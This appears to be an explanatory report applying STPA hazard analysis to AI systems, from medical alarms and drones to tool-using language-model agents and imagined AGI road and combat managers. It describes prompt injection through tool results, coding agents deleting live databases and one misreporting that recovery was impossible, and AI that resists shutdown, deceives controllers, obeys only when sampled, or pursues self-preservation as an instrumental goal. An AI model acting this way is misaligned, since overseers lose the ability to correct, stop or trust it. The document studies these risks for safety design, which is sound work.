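| Early warning of sepsis in premature infants | Linear regression | Clinician | 9 in data preparation, 12 in model development, 12 in clinical use |
| Insulin dosing in an artificial pancreas | Reinforcement learning | AI system | 17 in operation |
| Images for storyboards | Text-to-image generation | Artist | 22 in data preparation, 16 in integration with other models |

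The sepsis case is a useful comparison because its model is a linear regression, which is simple enough for a person to understand. Its hazards come largely from the people and data around it. For example, the training data might include tests that doctors ordered only because they already suspected sepsis. A model trained on those tests would look accurate but warn doctors too late to help.

The AI's role in this case can also change without any change to the software. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, it is feedback, and the doctor is the highest controller. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm becomes a command, and the warning system moves above the doctor in the diagram. PHASE has analysts draw both versions. This addition to Step 2 takes little work and could easily matter.

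In Step 1, Rismani and colleagues widened the losses to include privacy, creativity and the diversity of the images. They drew their boundaries around the processes of development and use, rather than around the model alone, because the people they consulted had little insight into what a model had learned and nobody could control it directly. Step 3 needed the least modification. Unsafe control actions fell into three groups: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and coordination failures, such as when the team responsible for ethical requirements delivers them after the product team has filtered the data.

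The insulin case shows why analysing operation alone is not enough. The AI uses readings from a glucose sensor to tell a pump how much insulin to deliver and when. The analysis of operation lists seven loss scenarios, including "improper design of the reward function" and poor training. These two are close to the single-factor entries that Leveson and Thomas warn against, since neither explains what is wrong. The analysis of the design stage describes two flaws that engineers can act on, namely a reward that favours quick drops in glucose over long-term health and a simulated training environment that leaves out some groups of patients.

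In Step 4, PHASE adds one class of scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. Rismani and colleagues call this class unique to AI, which seems too strong, since the untested change of catalyst at Moerdijk was a similar case. But chemical plants usually change catalysts less often than software companies change models, so the added class is still useful.

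The evidence behind PHASE is limited. The lead author carried out the analyses, with comments from the co-authors, and compared the hazards with published research and expert opinion. Comparing them with actual events would have been difficult in two of the cases, because the sepsis model was running but doctors were not using its output, and the insulin controller was still a research project. None of the three systems was an agent acting on its own over many steps. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that diagrams of boxes and arrows represent shared decisions and social influence poorly, and that different analysts may reach different results.

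### A clinician and a diagnostic program

In the sepsis case the doctor receives an alarm. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) examines what happens when the AI also explains its diagnosis. In the paper's control structure, a clinician runs the program, asks for clarification, verifies the result and makes the final diagnosis. The program supplies a diagnosis, and a separate module explains it, for instance by highlighting the part of an image that most influenced the result. The paper deliberately leaves out bad data and algorithm errors to concentrate on the interaction.

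The analysis lists four losses and five hazards, and derives 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. In one unsafe control action, the clinician accepts a diagnosis without checking it, and in another, the clinician ignores the AI altogether. The program can also give an incomplete or misleading explanation. Some of the listed hazards, such as a clinician relying too much on the program, are really causes, like "brake failure", and belong in Step 4.

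The analysis leads to six guidelines for the design of the program:

- Make explanations clear and clinically relevant.
- Show the system's status and how reliable its diagnosis is.
- Let clinicians ask for further explanation.
- Encourage them to trust the AI neither too much nor too little.
- Show when different methods of explanation disagree.
- Keep the mental workload low.

Hagiwara and colleagues tested only the idea behind the fifth guideline, that disagreement between explanations can warn of danger. They used 40 images of moles and melanomas and an older image classifier, AlexNet. Two methods that highlight regions of the image had an average overlap of 0.13, where 1 means they marked the same area. Two other methods, which rank concepts by importance, agreed much more closely, with an average similarity of 0.70.

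A warning based on overlap would appear for most patients, and clinicians would probably learn to dismiss it. Hagiwara and colleagues class agreement of 0.4 or less as low, but the average overlap was 0.13 with a variance of 0.01, so at least four in five of the images must have scored below 0.4. In the worked example, a clinician takes a second look at a suspicious mole because of an overlap of 0.363, which is nearly three times the average. Hagiwara and colleagues also do not report whether the classifier was wrong more often when the explanations disagreed. The guidelines are sensible proposals, but their effect on patients is unknown because no clinicians took part and the comparison included no real diagnostic errors.

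### A drone that flies itself

Senczyszyn and colleagues studied a controller with no human between its commands and the physical world. A small simulated drone must deliver a package in a forest, keep at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and land within half a metre of its target. One trained network handles the whole flight. The drone's readings and movements are continuous, so a context table covering all of them would be unmanageable.

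Their solution, RL-STPA, keeps Step 1 and replaces the control structure of Step 2 with phases of the mission: take-off and navigation, avoiding obstacles, and landing. The analyst identifies unsafe control actions for each phase, such as avoiding an obstacle too late or too weakly. The team then does much of Step 4 by experiment, disturbing the simulation with wind, sensor noise or delays and looking for conditions associated with unsafe behaviour. It uses the results to limit where the drone may fly and to change its reward or training, then repeats the cycle.

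For flying round an obstacle, the success rate fell as the wind rose:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The first row is the most instructive. Without wind, every flight round a single tree succeeded, but the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum. The success rate alone would not have shown this. The team saw the problem because Step 1 had defined insufficient distance as a hazard, and they added a penalty for it to the reward.

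Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second with obstacles like those in training, but their data are too limited to support this. They ran 20 flights in the baseline test, and 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in seven. They also extended the training to include wind, but did not publish the results. All flights took place in simulation.

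Replacing the control structure with phases of flight also leaves no obvious place in the analysis for an operator who calls the drone back too late or a manager who permits flights in bad weather. A team could avoid this by drawing the ordinary control structure as well and using the experiments only for the box that contains the network.

Engineers can keep more of standard STPA when they divide the task among several controllers. Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, analysed a motorway driving system with separate controllers for choosing the destination, planning manoeuvres and following the planned path. They identified 13 hazards, along with unsafe control actions such as steering when there is nothing to avoid. These preliminary results came from the design of an actual car and were not compared with crashes.

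### Language models that use tools

A language-model agent receives a task in ordinary language, chooses a tool such as an email program or a database, reads the result and chooses its next step. In STPA's terms, the model is the controller, its tool calls are the commands and the results are the feedback. But the results reach the model in the same stream of text as the user's instructions, so someone who plants an instruction in a web page or a document can use the feedback channel to direct the model. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which planted instructions led a coding agent to read private files on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and publish them.

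In the main example, a calendar agent can list events, change them and send emails. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Each tool works properly and no attacker is needed, because the harm comes from the way the agent combines the tools.

Doshi and colleagues derive losses from stakeholders' values, as in Step 1, and turn the resulting requirements into rules about the tools. One rule forbids including someone's private details in an email to anyone else, and another requires notifying every participant after each change. A program outside the agent checks every tool call before it takes effect and blocks it, allows it or asks the user. Like the direct line from the operator to the signals at the junction, this safeguard does not depend on the AI's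 cooperation.

Their much reduced version of STPA has no explicit control structure and does not go through the four types of unsafe control action. Going through them might have exposed a conflict between two of the rules. One rule, which they suggest as a cautious option, blocks all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. If the agent has to list events to find a clash, it can never send the notice that the other rule requires.

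To check the approach, Doshi and colleagues modelled the agent in Alloy, a language for logical specifications. Its software searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. This is stronger evidence than a few successful trials, but the result holds only if every piece of data is labelled correctly. The rules would still let the agent leak a medical appointment labelled "public". The researchers had planned but not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

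STPA can also be applied to an AI tool that performs STPA. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats the language model, the checks on its output and the engineer on call as controllers. It works through the four types of unsafe control action and identifies hazards such as a report sent out with unresolved errors, or two results that come from different versions of the model without anyone noticing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) covers coding agents inside an AI company, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) tabulates causes specific to AI.

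Real events are now available for comparison. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) recounts three cases in which coding agents deleted companies' live databases, and STPA's vocabulary fits them well:

- In July 2025 an agent on the Replit platform deleted a database during a declared freeze on changes, then told the user that restoring it was impossible. The platform restored it. Here the agent was also the user's controlled process, and its feedback was false.
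- In February 2026 an agent working for DataTalks.Club ran a command to destroy infrastructure on the basis of an outdated file. Its process model was stale, like that of the junction AI with late pictures.
- In April 2026 an agent at PocketOS found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database. It had a path for commands that would probably have been missing from any diagram of the intended design.

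Instructions to the agent did not prevent the deletion in any of the three incidents, and the data survived because of backups or recovery systems the agent could not reach. This supports Doshi and colleagues' decision to put the safeguards outside the agent, but it does not show that their method would have identified these hazards beforehand, since it is easy to fit a scenario to an accident afterward.

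*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) would allow a fairer test. An analyst who hasn't seen the registry could list the hazards of a particular kind of agent from its design alone, then count how many of the recorded events the list covers. The registry contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, and separates actual harm from attacks that researchers have only demonstrated. It appeared in September 2026, too late for the analyses above to use.

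## Where does the division between programmed goals and other risks come from?

The proposal to separate harm to an AI system's programmed goals from all its other risks comes from *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023). They studied a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) in charge of the roads in one Australian state. AGI loosely means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work about as well as people or better. Several of the researchers belong to a centre for human factors, the study of how people and technology work together, at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland.

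The researchers used a method called EAST Broken Links, not STPA. In this method, analysts go through the information that people and machines pass to one another and ask what would go wrong if each item failed to arrive. The researchers introduced the division afterwards, when they sorted the risks they had found.

### An imagined road manager

The AGI is called MILTON, short for Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network, and it begins operating around 2050. The team chose that date because the expert forecasts it relied on put the arrival of AGI between 2040 and 2070. The government owns MILTON, and a group of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it. MILTON directs self-driving cars, electronic signs, surveillance systems and other road infrastructure. Many people still drive their own cars, so it also has to reach them through apps, social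 media and radio.

MILTON has four goals:

- Safety: prevent accidents, reduce deaths and injuries, and make vehicles, infrastructure and people's behaviour on the road safer.
- Efficiency: reduce congestion and journey times, and move freight better.
- Environment: cut emissions and air pollution, protect natural resources and promote cleaner transport.
- Economy: make the transport system cheaper to run and support economic growth.

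McLean and colleagues call these "stated goals" in some places and "programmed goals" in others, with no apparent difference in meaning.

The team worked out the details in three online workshops. It also used a STAMP control structure of Australia's present road system, which some members had helped produce, to help decide who and what would belong to the imagined system. This is the study's main connection with STPA, but the team did not identify unsafe control actions.

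### How EAST Broken Links works

EAST stands for Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork. It describes a system as three networks, which six of the authors drew up for MILTON in a two-day workshop:

| Network | What it connects | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Five broad tasks, such as monitoring the roads and managing public relations | 15 |
| Actors | 33 people, organisations and machines, including cyclists, police, insurers and MILTON itself | 546 |
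| Information | 41 items, such as traffic status, complaints and MILTON's plans | 433 |

The team then combined the networks, listing the information that one task needs from another and that one actor needs from another. To "break" a link, an analyst supposes that one of these items does not get through and writes down the consequence. The analyst repeats this for every item on every link. Some results for MILTON were:

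| From | To | Missing information | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILTON | Vehicle manufacturers | Crash and injury data | Manufacturers do not improve the protection of people in cars |
| Connected self-driving cars | MILTON | Traffic status | MILTON cannot plan routes and manage traffic efficiently |
| MILTON | State government | Environmental data | The government cannot manage the environmental impact of the roads |
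| MILTON | Its human controllers | MILTON's plans | The controllers do not know what MILTON is planning and cannot keep enough control over it |

Such broken links already exist. McLean and colleagues point out that police crash reports often record what the law requires but leave out information that would help prevent future crashes. McLean and colleagues prefer EAST to failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) because FMEA examines components in isolation, which is much the same reason Leveson prefers STPA.

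One author broke the links and a second reviewed the results, which the rest of the team then discussed and revised.

### The 363 risks

The analysis identified 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between actors. Another author coded each risk by the goals it would harm, and the team added categories for risks that did not match a goal. A risk could have several codes. For example, if MILTON lacks the status of the connected vehicles, it cannot manage them safely or efficiently, so this risk was coded under both goals.

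| Category | Between tasks | Between actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Programmed goals** | | | |
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| **Outside the goals** | | | |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Escape from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

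The 363 risks received 488 codes, 354 for the goals and 134 outside them. Because a risk can have more than one code, these totals don't show the share of risks that lie outside the goals. If no risk had more than one code outside the goals, 134 risks (37%) would have such a code. If every risk in the smaller categories outside the goals also concerned public relations, the number would be 73 (20%).

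The same overlap affects one of the study's main figures, McLean and colleagues' claim that more than 80% of the risks related to safety and efficiency. Adding the safety and efficiency counts gives 315, or 87% of the 363 risks, but this counts a risk twice if it has both codes. The true share could be as low as 50%. It exceeds 80% only if fewer than 25 risks have both codes, which seems unlikely because the team says that multiple codes were common and gives this pair as its example.

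The team also coded whether each risk would hold back learning or improvement in MILTON, in the road system or in both. McLean and colleagues describe the damage to MILTON's learning as a core finding. However, the counts for the three codes add up to 362, so almost every risk seems to have received one. Missing information makes it harder to learn almost by definition, and engineers can't use a code that applies to nearly every risk to decide which ones to deal with first.

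### A class of leftovers

McLean and colleagues define the four goals but not the five categories outside them. Those categories have little in common except that they did not match any of the four goals, and most have little to do with what an AI might try to achieve.

More than half of the codes outside the goals concern public relations. In a typical case, the public hears too little about how well MILTON is meeting its goals and loses trust in it, and eventually the system is shut down. A government's new toll system could be shut down for the same reason. The aim of winning over the public comes from the team's design, which includes managing public relations as one of five tasks. If the government had listed public trust as a fifth goal, 73 codes would have moved from the lower half of the table to the upper half without any change in the AI or the roads.

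Design and compliance account for another 37 codes. Judging by their names, they are also familiar concerns in any large engineering project. The remaining 24 codes cover escape from human control and self-preservation. They make up 18% of the codes outside the goals and 5% of all codes.

Even these 24 are not all about motives. McLean and colleagues give six examples of how MILTON might remove itself from human control. In four of them, the controllers can't supervise MILTON properly because they lack information about its behaviour, its plans, the scenarios it has imagined or its awareness of the situation. An STPA analyst would call this missing feedback. A power station's operators would face a similar problem if their displays went blank, but we wouldn't describe that as the power station removing itself from their control.

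The other two examples do involve conduct that nobody asked for. In one, MILTON never receives its objective functions (the formal statement of its goals) and may choose its own goals. In the other, MILTON does not explain its decisions to its controllers, they stop trusting it, and it may begin to deceive them. The study includes no example labelled as self-preservation.

The boundary between the two classes is also unclear. McLean and colleagues describe the escape examples as "safety risks", although safety is one of the four goals. They list a failure to publish financial data under the economy, but the consequence they give is that the public does not trust MILTON. Both choices are defensible if a risk can have several codes, but they make it hard to use the division to sort risks into two separate groups.

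A category for leftover risks is still useful. If the team had recorded only harm to the four goals, it would have had nowhere to put the risk of an AI that its controllers can't supervise, except perhaps as a vague threat to safety. The category also reminds designers that a list of goals never includes everything people care about. But an engineer who knows only that a risk is "outside the goals" has almost no idea how to address it. A monthly report might remedy public distrust, but a system that resists being switched off would need a very different remedy.

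### What the counts measure

The numbers in the table are counts of broken links. McLean and colleagues did not estimate how likely each break was or how much harm it would do. One successful attempt by MILTON to prevent its own shutdown could do more harm than a hundred missing traffic reports, so the 183 codes for safety and three for self-preservation do not mean that safety risks are 61 times as common or as serious as self-preservation risks.

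The counts also depend on how finely the team divided the information. All six published examples of environmental risks involve a single item, "environmental data", and all six economic examples involve "financial data", but the items relevant to safety include crash and injury data, hazards, incidents and road conditions. If the team had split environmental data into emissions, noise and water pollution, the environmental count would probably have risen without any change in the harm the roads cause.

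A more basic problem is that removing information mainly produces cases where someone acts badly, or fails to act, because they don't know something. This helps show what happens when MILTON does not hear about a crash, but it is a poor way to find out what MILTON might do when it has all the information it needs and pursues a goal too hard.

McLean and colleagues discuss several dangers of that second kind. MILTON might use social media to turn people against human drivers, lobby the government, persuade insurers to raise premiums, or make the roads less usable for vehicles it doesn't control. It might one day recommend abolishing the road system because too many people die on the roads. None of this requires a broken link, and the campaigns against human drivers would work better with every link intact. The team identified these possibilities partly from the map, which showed that apps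 and social media connect many of the actors, and partly from earlier writing on AGI. That writing includes Nick Bostrom's argument that a sufficiently intelligent system will adopt instrumental goals, such as avoiding deactivation, because they help with almost any main goal.

EAST Broken Links also leaves the analyst to think of a motive for withholding information. McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON might hide bad crash figures so that nobody takes away some of its functions or its autonomy. A damaged cable could keep the same figures from MILTON's controllers, and the method would lead the analyst to the missing figures in both cases.

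The junction example shows how much a search for missing messages can overlook, even when the AI has no aims of its own. Breaking the link from the cameras to the AI would reveal that the AI might give drivers a green light without detecting someone on the crossing. That test alone would not reveal the danger of pictures that arrive four seconds late. It would also miss the flawed ambulance rule, because the AI receives the pictures but doesn't use them. STPA has a better chance of finding both problems because analysts also consider stale data and examine the control algorithm.

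False information is another gap. The Replit agent's message that nobody could restore the deleted database got through, but it was wrong. This matters for one of the study's main recommendations, that human controllers should have access to MILTON's "mind", including its data, simulations and plans. Such access would help if the information were missing because of an oversight. If the AI had begun to deceive its controllers, as in the team's own example, they would also need a way to check that it was following the plans it showed them.

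### How far to trust the study

McLean and colleagues acknowledge as weaknesses that they had to invent the system and that nobody outside the team checked the networks or the risks. In their defence, they point out that some of them developed EAST, that the team has long experience in road safety, and that no experts on AGI road managers exist.

This last point is true, but outsiders could have checked parts of the work. Traffic engineers know what happens when hazard warnings don't reach drivers, and a second group of researchers could have sorted the same 363 risks to see whether their categories matched. Without such a check, it is hard to know how much of the result depends on the people who designed the imagined system, drew its networks, broke the links and sorted the consequences. They also chose to include "threats to AGI", "AGI awareness" and "imagination" in the system's information.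 A team that left these out might have found fewer risks of escape or self-preservation.

The study also leaves out cyberattacks and anything MILTON might do with unrestricted access to the internet. The network of actors has 546 links, but the team broke only those with MILTON at one end. There could be at most 64 of these, one in each direction between MILTON and each of the 32 other actors, so the team left most of the network unexamined. Accidents like the one in Moscow, where the software's model of the aircraft differed from the pilots' understanding of it, suggest that trouble can arise between any two controllers. McLean and colleagues describe their results as only a subset of the potential risks.

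### The combat aircraft

Much the same team studied another imagined AGI, which controlled an uncrewed combat aircraft, and sorted the risks differently. *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) uses EAST Broken Links and a second method, Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes. Work domain analysis maps a system's purposes and values, and the functions and equipment that serve them. In the Broken Nodes version, analysts suppose that one item on the map fails and ask what would follow.

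They arrived at five categories:

- sub-optimal performance, where the AGI does its job badly
- goal alignment, which concerns a mismatch between the AGI's goals and what people want
- super-intelligence, where the AGI becomes too capable for people to manage
- over-control, or an excess of control
- enfeeblement, which usually means that people lose abilities by relying on machines.

Salmon and colleagues conclude that the armed forces' existing design processes can deal with most of the risks of poor performance. They regard goal alignment and super-intelligence as new to conventional safety management, and call for controls on the developers, inside the AGI, and in the system of people and organisations around it. *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier conference paper about the aircraft, identifies the most critical risks as those in which the AGI pursues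 its goals at the expense of other values or becomes too intelligent for people to manage.

This finding complicates the two-class division. If MILTON reduced congestion by making the roads so unpleasant for cyclists that they gave up cycling, it would be pursuing efficiency, a goal its designers gave it. But the cyclists would lose a freedom that none of the four goals clearly protects, so the harm would fall outside the goals. An analyst who took "outside the programmed goals" to mean "caused by an aim the AI acquired on its own" would look for such an aim and find none. The aircraft categories avoid this confusion because they mostly describe how a harm comes about, while the MILTON categories mostly describe what it damages.

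The second method may also have helped, because breaking a value, such as sparing civilians, comes closer than breaking a message to describing an AI that would complete its mission at any cost. But the aircraft, like MILTON, was imaginary, and which risks analysts judge "most critical" in such a system depends heavily on what they assume an AGI would be like.

### The earlier review of 16 articles

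Some of those assumptions were already in the literature. For *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), McLean, Read and colleagues searched three databases in August 2020 for journal articles about the risks of AI at or above human level. The search returned 136 results, of which 39 were duplicates. After screening the rest and following up the references, the team included 16 articles.

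Half of the 16 articles were philosophical discussions. Five used modelling, two assessed existing legal or risk-management standards, and one was a survey of public attitudes. In one of the modelling papers, Barrett and Baum used fault trees to trace how an artificial superintelligence might cause a catastrophe. Only three articles specified what the AI would be doing. With MILTON, the team tried to fill that gap by specifying a particular job in a particular place.

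The review found few articles partly because the team excluded books, conference papers and preprints, although it acknowledged that much of the writing on AGI risk appears there. The review therefore covers what journals had published by 2020 reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to what researchers knew.

McLean and colleagues grouped the risks in the 16 articles into six categories:

- AGI removing itself from the control of its human owners or managers
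- AGI being given unsafe goals, or developing them
- development of unsafe AGI
- AGI with poor ethics, morals and values
- inadequate management of AGI
- existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

These categories have since reached a wider audience through *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), part of the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risk frameworks kept at MIT.

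The two-class division does not appear in this list. The second category covers both the goals that people give an AI and the goals it develops itself, which the division might seem meant to separate. The list does contain the escape category, in nearly the same words as the MILTON study used two years later, so the team had a label for this danger before it broke any links. The 21 escape codes are therefore weak evidence that EAST Broken Links reveals such risks independently, though the danger may still be real.

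### Has anyone used the division with STPA?

No study published by late 2026 appears to combine this division with STPA. The closest studies organise risks differently. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) follows STPA's standard steps. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* starts from types of control system and the factors that could cause control to fail. Rismani and colleagues record each unsafe control action in STPA's usual five parts, none of which refers to a programmed goal.

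Members of the MILTON team also used STAMP again in *Towards safer skies* (Jackson, Salmon and Read, 2026), to evaluate how Australia keeps remotely piloted aircraft safe. They propose control actions and feedback to close the gaps they found, with a national strategy as a key measure. Because people fly these aircraft, the question of an AI's own goals hardly arises.

One of the eight hazards in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is that the safeguards around an AI model do not match its actual capabilities or autonomy. At MILTON's scale, such a mismatch could let a badly trained model cause crashes, which would harm a programmed goal. It could also let a capable model act beyond its controllers' reach. An analyst combining STPA with the division of risks would therefore have to ask which loss would follow, and why, before assigning this hazard to a class.

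## Where do an AI system's own goals appear in the analysis?

An analyst using STPA looks for causes only in Step 4, after listing the losses, hazards and unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas describe hazards as conditions that are unsafe "regardless of the cause", whether that cause is a technical fault, a design error or a flawed requirement. An aim that the AI acquired on its own is another possible cause. Side goals such as "the AI tries to preserve itself" therefore belong in the loss scenarios, as "brake failure" does, rather than in the list of hazards.

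Descriptions of unsafe control actions also leave out motives. For example, "The AI gives green while a pedestrian is on the crossing" describes only the behavior that engineers need to prevent. The handbook excludes a controller's mistaken beliefs from these descriptions because they are causes, and the same reasoning applies to its goals.

STPA already treats attackers as one more possible cause to consider in Step 4, and a team can treat the AI's own aims the same way. Unlike an attacker, who usually has to break into the control loop, the AI is already part of it and may supply some of the feedback people use to supervise it.

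This arrangement lets engineers protect pedestrians without first deciding whether a traffic program can have goals, but they will find a side goal only if someone thinks of it in Step 4.

### Four reasons why "suspend" might fail

In the first draft of the junction's design, the operator's "suspend" command reaches the signals only through the AI software. Suppose the camera pictures are stale and a pedestrian is on the crossing. The AI stays in charge, gives drivers a green light, and a car hits the pedestrian. The loss is L-1 whatever the explanation, but there are at least four explanations, and each calls for a different remedy:

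| Cause | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The operator sends the command late | Suspending the AI causes queues and complaints, so the operator waits to see whether the pictures recover | A rule that the operator must suspend at the first alarm, with no blame for the queues |
| The software misreads the command | The operator means "hand over the signals now", but the software takes it to mean "stop adapting after the next green light" | One fixed meaning for the command, and confirmation from the signals |
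| A reward for traffic flow outweighs the command | In training, the AI scored higher by clearing a queue first than by obeying at once | A reward under which ignoring the command never pays |
| The AI resists because it aims to keep running | The AI acts to avoid suspension, whatever the traffic is like | A command path that the AI cannot block, and monitoring that does not depend on its reports |

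The late command is an unsafe control action by the operator. In the other three cases, the operator's command is sound, but the controlled process does not carry it out. Leveson and Thomas list conflicting commands and an "incorrect priority scheme" among the reasons this can happen, so their list already covers even an AI that ranks traffic flow above obeying the operator.

A direct line from the operator to the signals, recommended earlier for frozen software, would handle all three cases because it wouldn't depend on the AI's cooperation. The AI's motives would still matter, because a misread command is a fixed flaw, while a capable system that aims to keep running might look for another way to do so. For instance, it could report that its pictures are current, so that the operator sees no reason to press the button. Engineers who take that scenario seriously will protect the feedback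 as well as the command.

### A table of causes specific to AI

Engineers who are used to signals and cameras may not think of an AI's motives on their own. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Steve Barrett and four colleagues, provides a table of prompts for a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI system, much as the operator controls the AI at the junction. Each row links a hazard and a command to a type of loss scenario, a cause, and the property of AI behind it. Safety engineers can read the table from effect to cause. A second version, for people who write rules for AI, runs from cause to effect and shows, for example, what deception could lead to.

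One row concerns the choice between letting an AI continue and using its kill switch. In this row, the AI's goals differ from those its designers intended, and it obeys only commands that do not interfere with its own goals. The hazard column lists only the system's failure to meet "safety constraint X". The AI's side goal appears in the columns for causes, where STPA would put it.

An AI like this could look obedient for a long time. Suspending the junction AI at three in the morning barely reduces traffic flow, so a successful test then reveals little about whether it would obey at rush hour. The operators would need to test the command when suspending the AI would greatly reduce traffic flow.

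Barrett and colleagues describe four ways in which an AI's goals can lead it to disobey. The examples from the junction are new:

| The AI's goals | Example at the junction |
|---|---|
| It serves the intended objectives, and understands them better than the controller does | The operator suspends the AI just before an ambulance arrives. The AI delays the handover because the timetable would stop the ambulance |
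| It pursues only some of the intended objectives | Its training covered safety and traffic flow but never obedience to the operator |
| It ranks the intended objectives in the wrong order | It obeys the operator only if the queues are short |
| It has separate goals | It avoids suspension even when the road is empty |

Disobedience may not always be dangerous, as the first row illustrates. The operator can make mistakes, and "the operator suspends the AI while an ambulance is approaching" is an unsafe control action. But an AI that can refuse commands may refuse good ones too. A reasonable compromise is to let the AI warn the operator but not overrule them.

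Barrett and colleagues list the kill-switch row under unsafe control actions and attribute it to the controller's wrong process model. People fail to use the switch, or use it for the wrong length of time, because they are mistaken about the AI's goals. Elsewhere they describe the same mismatch as a problem in the controlled process, which receives a command and does not comply. A side goal can both mislead the operator and lead the AI to ignore the command, and these problems need different remedies. Better tests would correct the operator's beliefs, but once the AI has decided to ignore the switch, only one that works without the AI's cooperation would help.

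The worked example is an imaginary AI agent that reads intercepted chats for an intelligence agency and flags bomb threats. The only hazard is a threat that nobody identifies. The AI might miss one because its training made it value privacy too highly, or because it stopped flagging a term that produced too many false alarms. It might also work out which chats its supervisors will sample and follow their instructions only in those. The motives range from well-meaning to deceptive, but all the scenarios lead to the same hazard and loss.

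Barrett and colleagues call the table preliminary and incomplete. It covers only the operating phase and leaves out groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves, and AI systems that act as controllers. For the junction, the table therefore applies to the operator's supervision of the AI but not to the AI's control of the lights. They did not compare their approach with other methods, and they do not claim that it is the best or that any hazard analysis finds every danger. They acknowledge that there can be no evidence yet on whether the approach would work for AI at or above human level. If people cannot control such a system at all, no control structure will be effective, though they suggest that trying to draw one could at least persuade designers not to build the system.

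### Three readings of the division

Programmed goals and other risks look like two clear classes until an analyst has to sort an actual event. The division can then mean three things. It can concern which objective the event harms, which aim drove the AI's act, or whether anyone asked for the act. Three invented events at the junction show how the answers can diverge:

| Event | Objective harmed | Aim behind the act | Did anyone ask for it? |
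|---|---|---|---|
| The AI keeps the light green to clear a queue, and a car hits a pedestrian | Safety, which the city gave the AI | Traffic flow, which the city gave the AI | No |
| On the city's orders, the AI stores pictures of pedestrians' faces to detect people better | Privacy, which is not among its objectives | Safety, which the city gave the AI | Yes |
| The AI hides a fault from the operator to stay in use, and traffic runs normally | None of its objectives, though the operator has less control | Staying in use, which nobody gave it | No |

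Only the first event belongs with the programmed goals if events are classified by the objective harmed. The first two belong there if events are classified by the aim, and only the second does if the test is whether someone asked for the act. An analyst who reports that "a third of the risks lie outside the programmed goals" has to say which test they used.

In STPA, an AI system's own goals appear in Step 4. The objectives that people want to protect appear as losses in Step 1, and the instructions people gave appear in the commands and permissions of the control structure. Investigators can usually establish the harm from the damage and the instructions from written records. To identify the system's goals, they have to infer what a trained network was pursuing, which is much harder and sometimes impossible.

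The first two readings combine into a two-by-two table. In every cell, the operator presses "suspend" and the AI carries on:

| | A stated objective suffers | Only something outside the stated objectives suffers |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI carries on to serve a programmed goal** | It keeps the traffic moving, and a car hits a pedestrian | It keeps the traffic moving and nobody is hurt, but the operator cannot stop it |
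| **The AI carries on for the sake of a goal nobody gave it** | It keeps itself running, and a car hits a pedestrian | It keeps itself running and nobody is hurt, but the operator cannot stop it |

Dividing risks into two classes works for the top left and bottom right cells, where the aim and the harm belong to the same class. In the top right cell, the people in charge lose control because the AI is doing what they built it to do. In the bottom left cell, an ordinary road injury results from an aim that has nothing to do with roads, and an analyst who classified the injury as a "safety" problem might never look for that aim.

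Most of McLean and colleagues' categories for MILTON, the imagined road manager, correspond to the columns. But "self-preservation" is a motive, so it corresponds to the rows, which is probably why their division can seem to be about an AI's own goals.

### How a harmless goal can lead to resistance

The top right cell rests on an argument that predates today's AI systems. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless. He predicts that any sufficiently advanced AI will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrates this with a chess-playing robot that chooses whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. If someone turns it off, it will play no more chess, so being turned off scores very badly by its own standards. The robot therefore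 acts to prevent this, without anyone having to program it to fear being switched off.

Bostrom (2012) states the argument more generally in *The Superintelligent Will*. Suppose an agent has a final goal, something it values for its own sake, that extends into the future. The agent can often do more for that goal if it still exists later, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. Survival is then an *instrumental goal*, one adopted as a means to something else. Because this reasoning works for a wide range of final goals, Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to arrive at the same instrumental goals, and calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and notes that nobody would say people have a drive to file tax returns, even though they file them to stay out of trouble.

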